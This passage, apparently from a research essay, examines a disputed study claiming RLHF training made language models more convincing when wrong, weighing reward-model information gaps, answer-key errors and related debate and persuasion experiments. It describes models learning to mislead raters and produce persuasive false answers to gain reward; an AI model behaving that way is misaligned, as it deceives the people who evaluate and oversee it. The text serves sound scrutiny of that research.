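In another run, they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that saw no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, although it had when they reproduced the original setup. Either the newer model or the reasoning step seems to have removed that decline, but they didn't test which.

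The programming run had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit could have pushed the model towards dense code that raters found hard to follow, but they didn't retrain the programming model to find out.

### The reply, and what remains of the claim

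According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that the limited information was part of the design, because people who evaluate AI outputs also work with limited information. The first author pointed out that the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues hadn't seen the full story either.

This is a reasonable defence of a weak reward model. A person with three minutes can't read 5,000 tokens carefully, and Wen and colleagues wanted a reward with human weaknesses. But their raters could search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. In the earlier study, a program checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones for the judges, and in the debates a second AI model argued for the other answer. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after hearing from one model, compared with 60% when they saw only the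 question and options.

The reply is less convincing about the shortened stories, because the missing text was withheld from the model being trained, not from the person judging its answers. Hurried raters are a normal part of RLHF, but a developer who wants correct answers wouldn't normally ask a model about a story while withholding nine tenths of it. The original paper doesn't discuss either choice, although an appendix lists the training inputs for the reading task without mentioning the passage.

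Wen and colleagues described their training as standard practice, in contrast to experiments that deliberately induce misleading behaviour. That description now looks doubtful for the reading runs. Their results show that RLHF can make a model more misleading when neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to answer correctly. The results provide much less evidence about what happens when both have it.

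A control in the original paper fits this narrower conclusion. Wen and colleagues also trained models with the gold label as the reward, and had raters judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the raters' false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. So whether RLHF made mistakes much more convincing depended on the reward. The control is also evidence against wrong keys as the explanation, since the same key supplied the labels for both kinds of run.

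Other experiments suggest that the underlying risk is real. Khan and colleagues had a single AI model argue for an assigned answer, and made it more persuasive by generating several drafts and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. An AI judge's accuracy fell as the arguments became more persuasive, though it rose with persuasiveness when two models argued against each other. However, the judge couldn't read the story, so the experiment has the same information gap as the disputed training.

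*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased users' satisfaction and the amount of misleading language, such as unverified claims and true statements that leave a false impression. It did not measure whether this language led anyone to accept a false answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback. But they dispute how much the reading and programming experiments show about RLHF with hired annotators.

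### Repeating the human study

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, and tested only the general reward for reading. Their result shows that training with the full story can make a model more accurate, but not whether its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. A model that goes from 49% to 72% accuracy still gets 28% of answers wrong, and raters could accept a larger share of those wrong answers than before.

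To find out, someone would have to show the repaired model's answers to raters, and the key would need more care than it did in the original study. Because the new model is usually right, more of its apparent errors would really be faults in the key. If the two models' mistakes are independent, accuracies of 49% and 72% mean they are both right about 2.5 times as often as they are both wrong. If 6.5% of all keys were wrong, about 15% of the questions that both models appeared to fail would have a wrong key. If 10.9% were wrong, 23% would.

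At 23%, wrong keys could in principle produce almost all of a rise as large as the original, but only if raters went from rejecting every mislabelled answer to accepting every one. Careful readers could largely rule this out by rechecking the questions that both models appeared to fail (about 100 in a study of the same size), without seeing the models' arguments or the raters' verdicts. They should also recheck a random sample of the answers that the key accepts.
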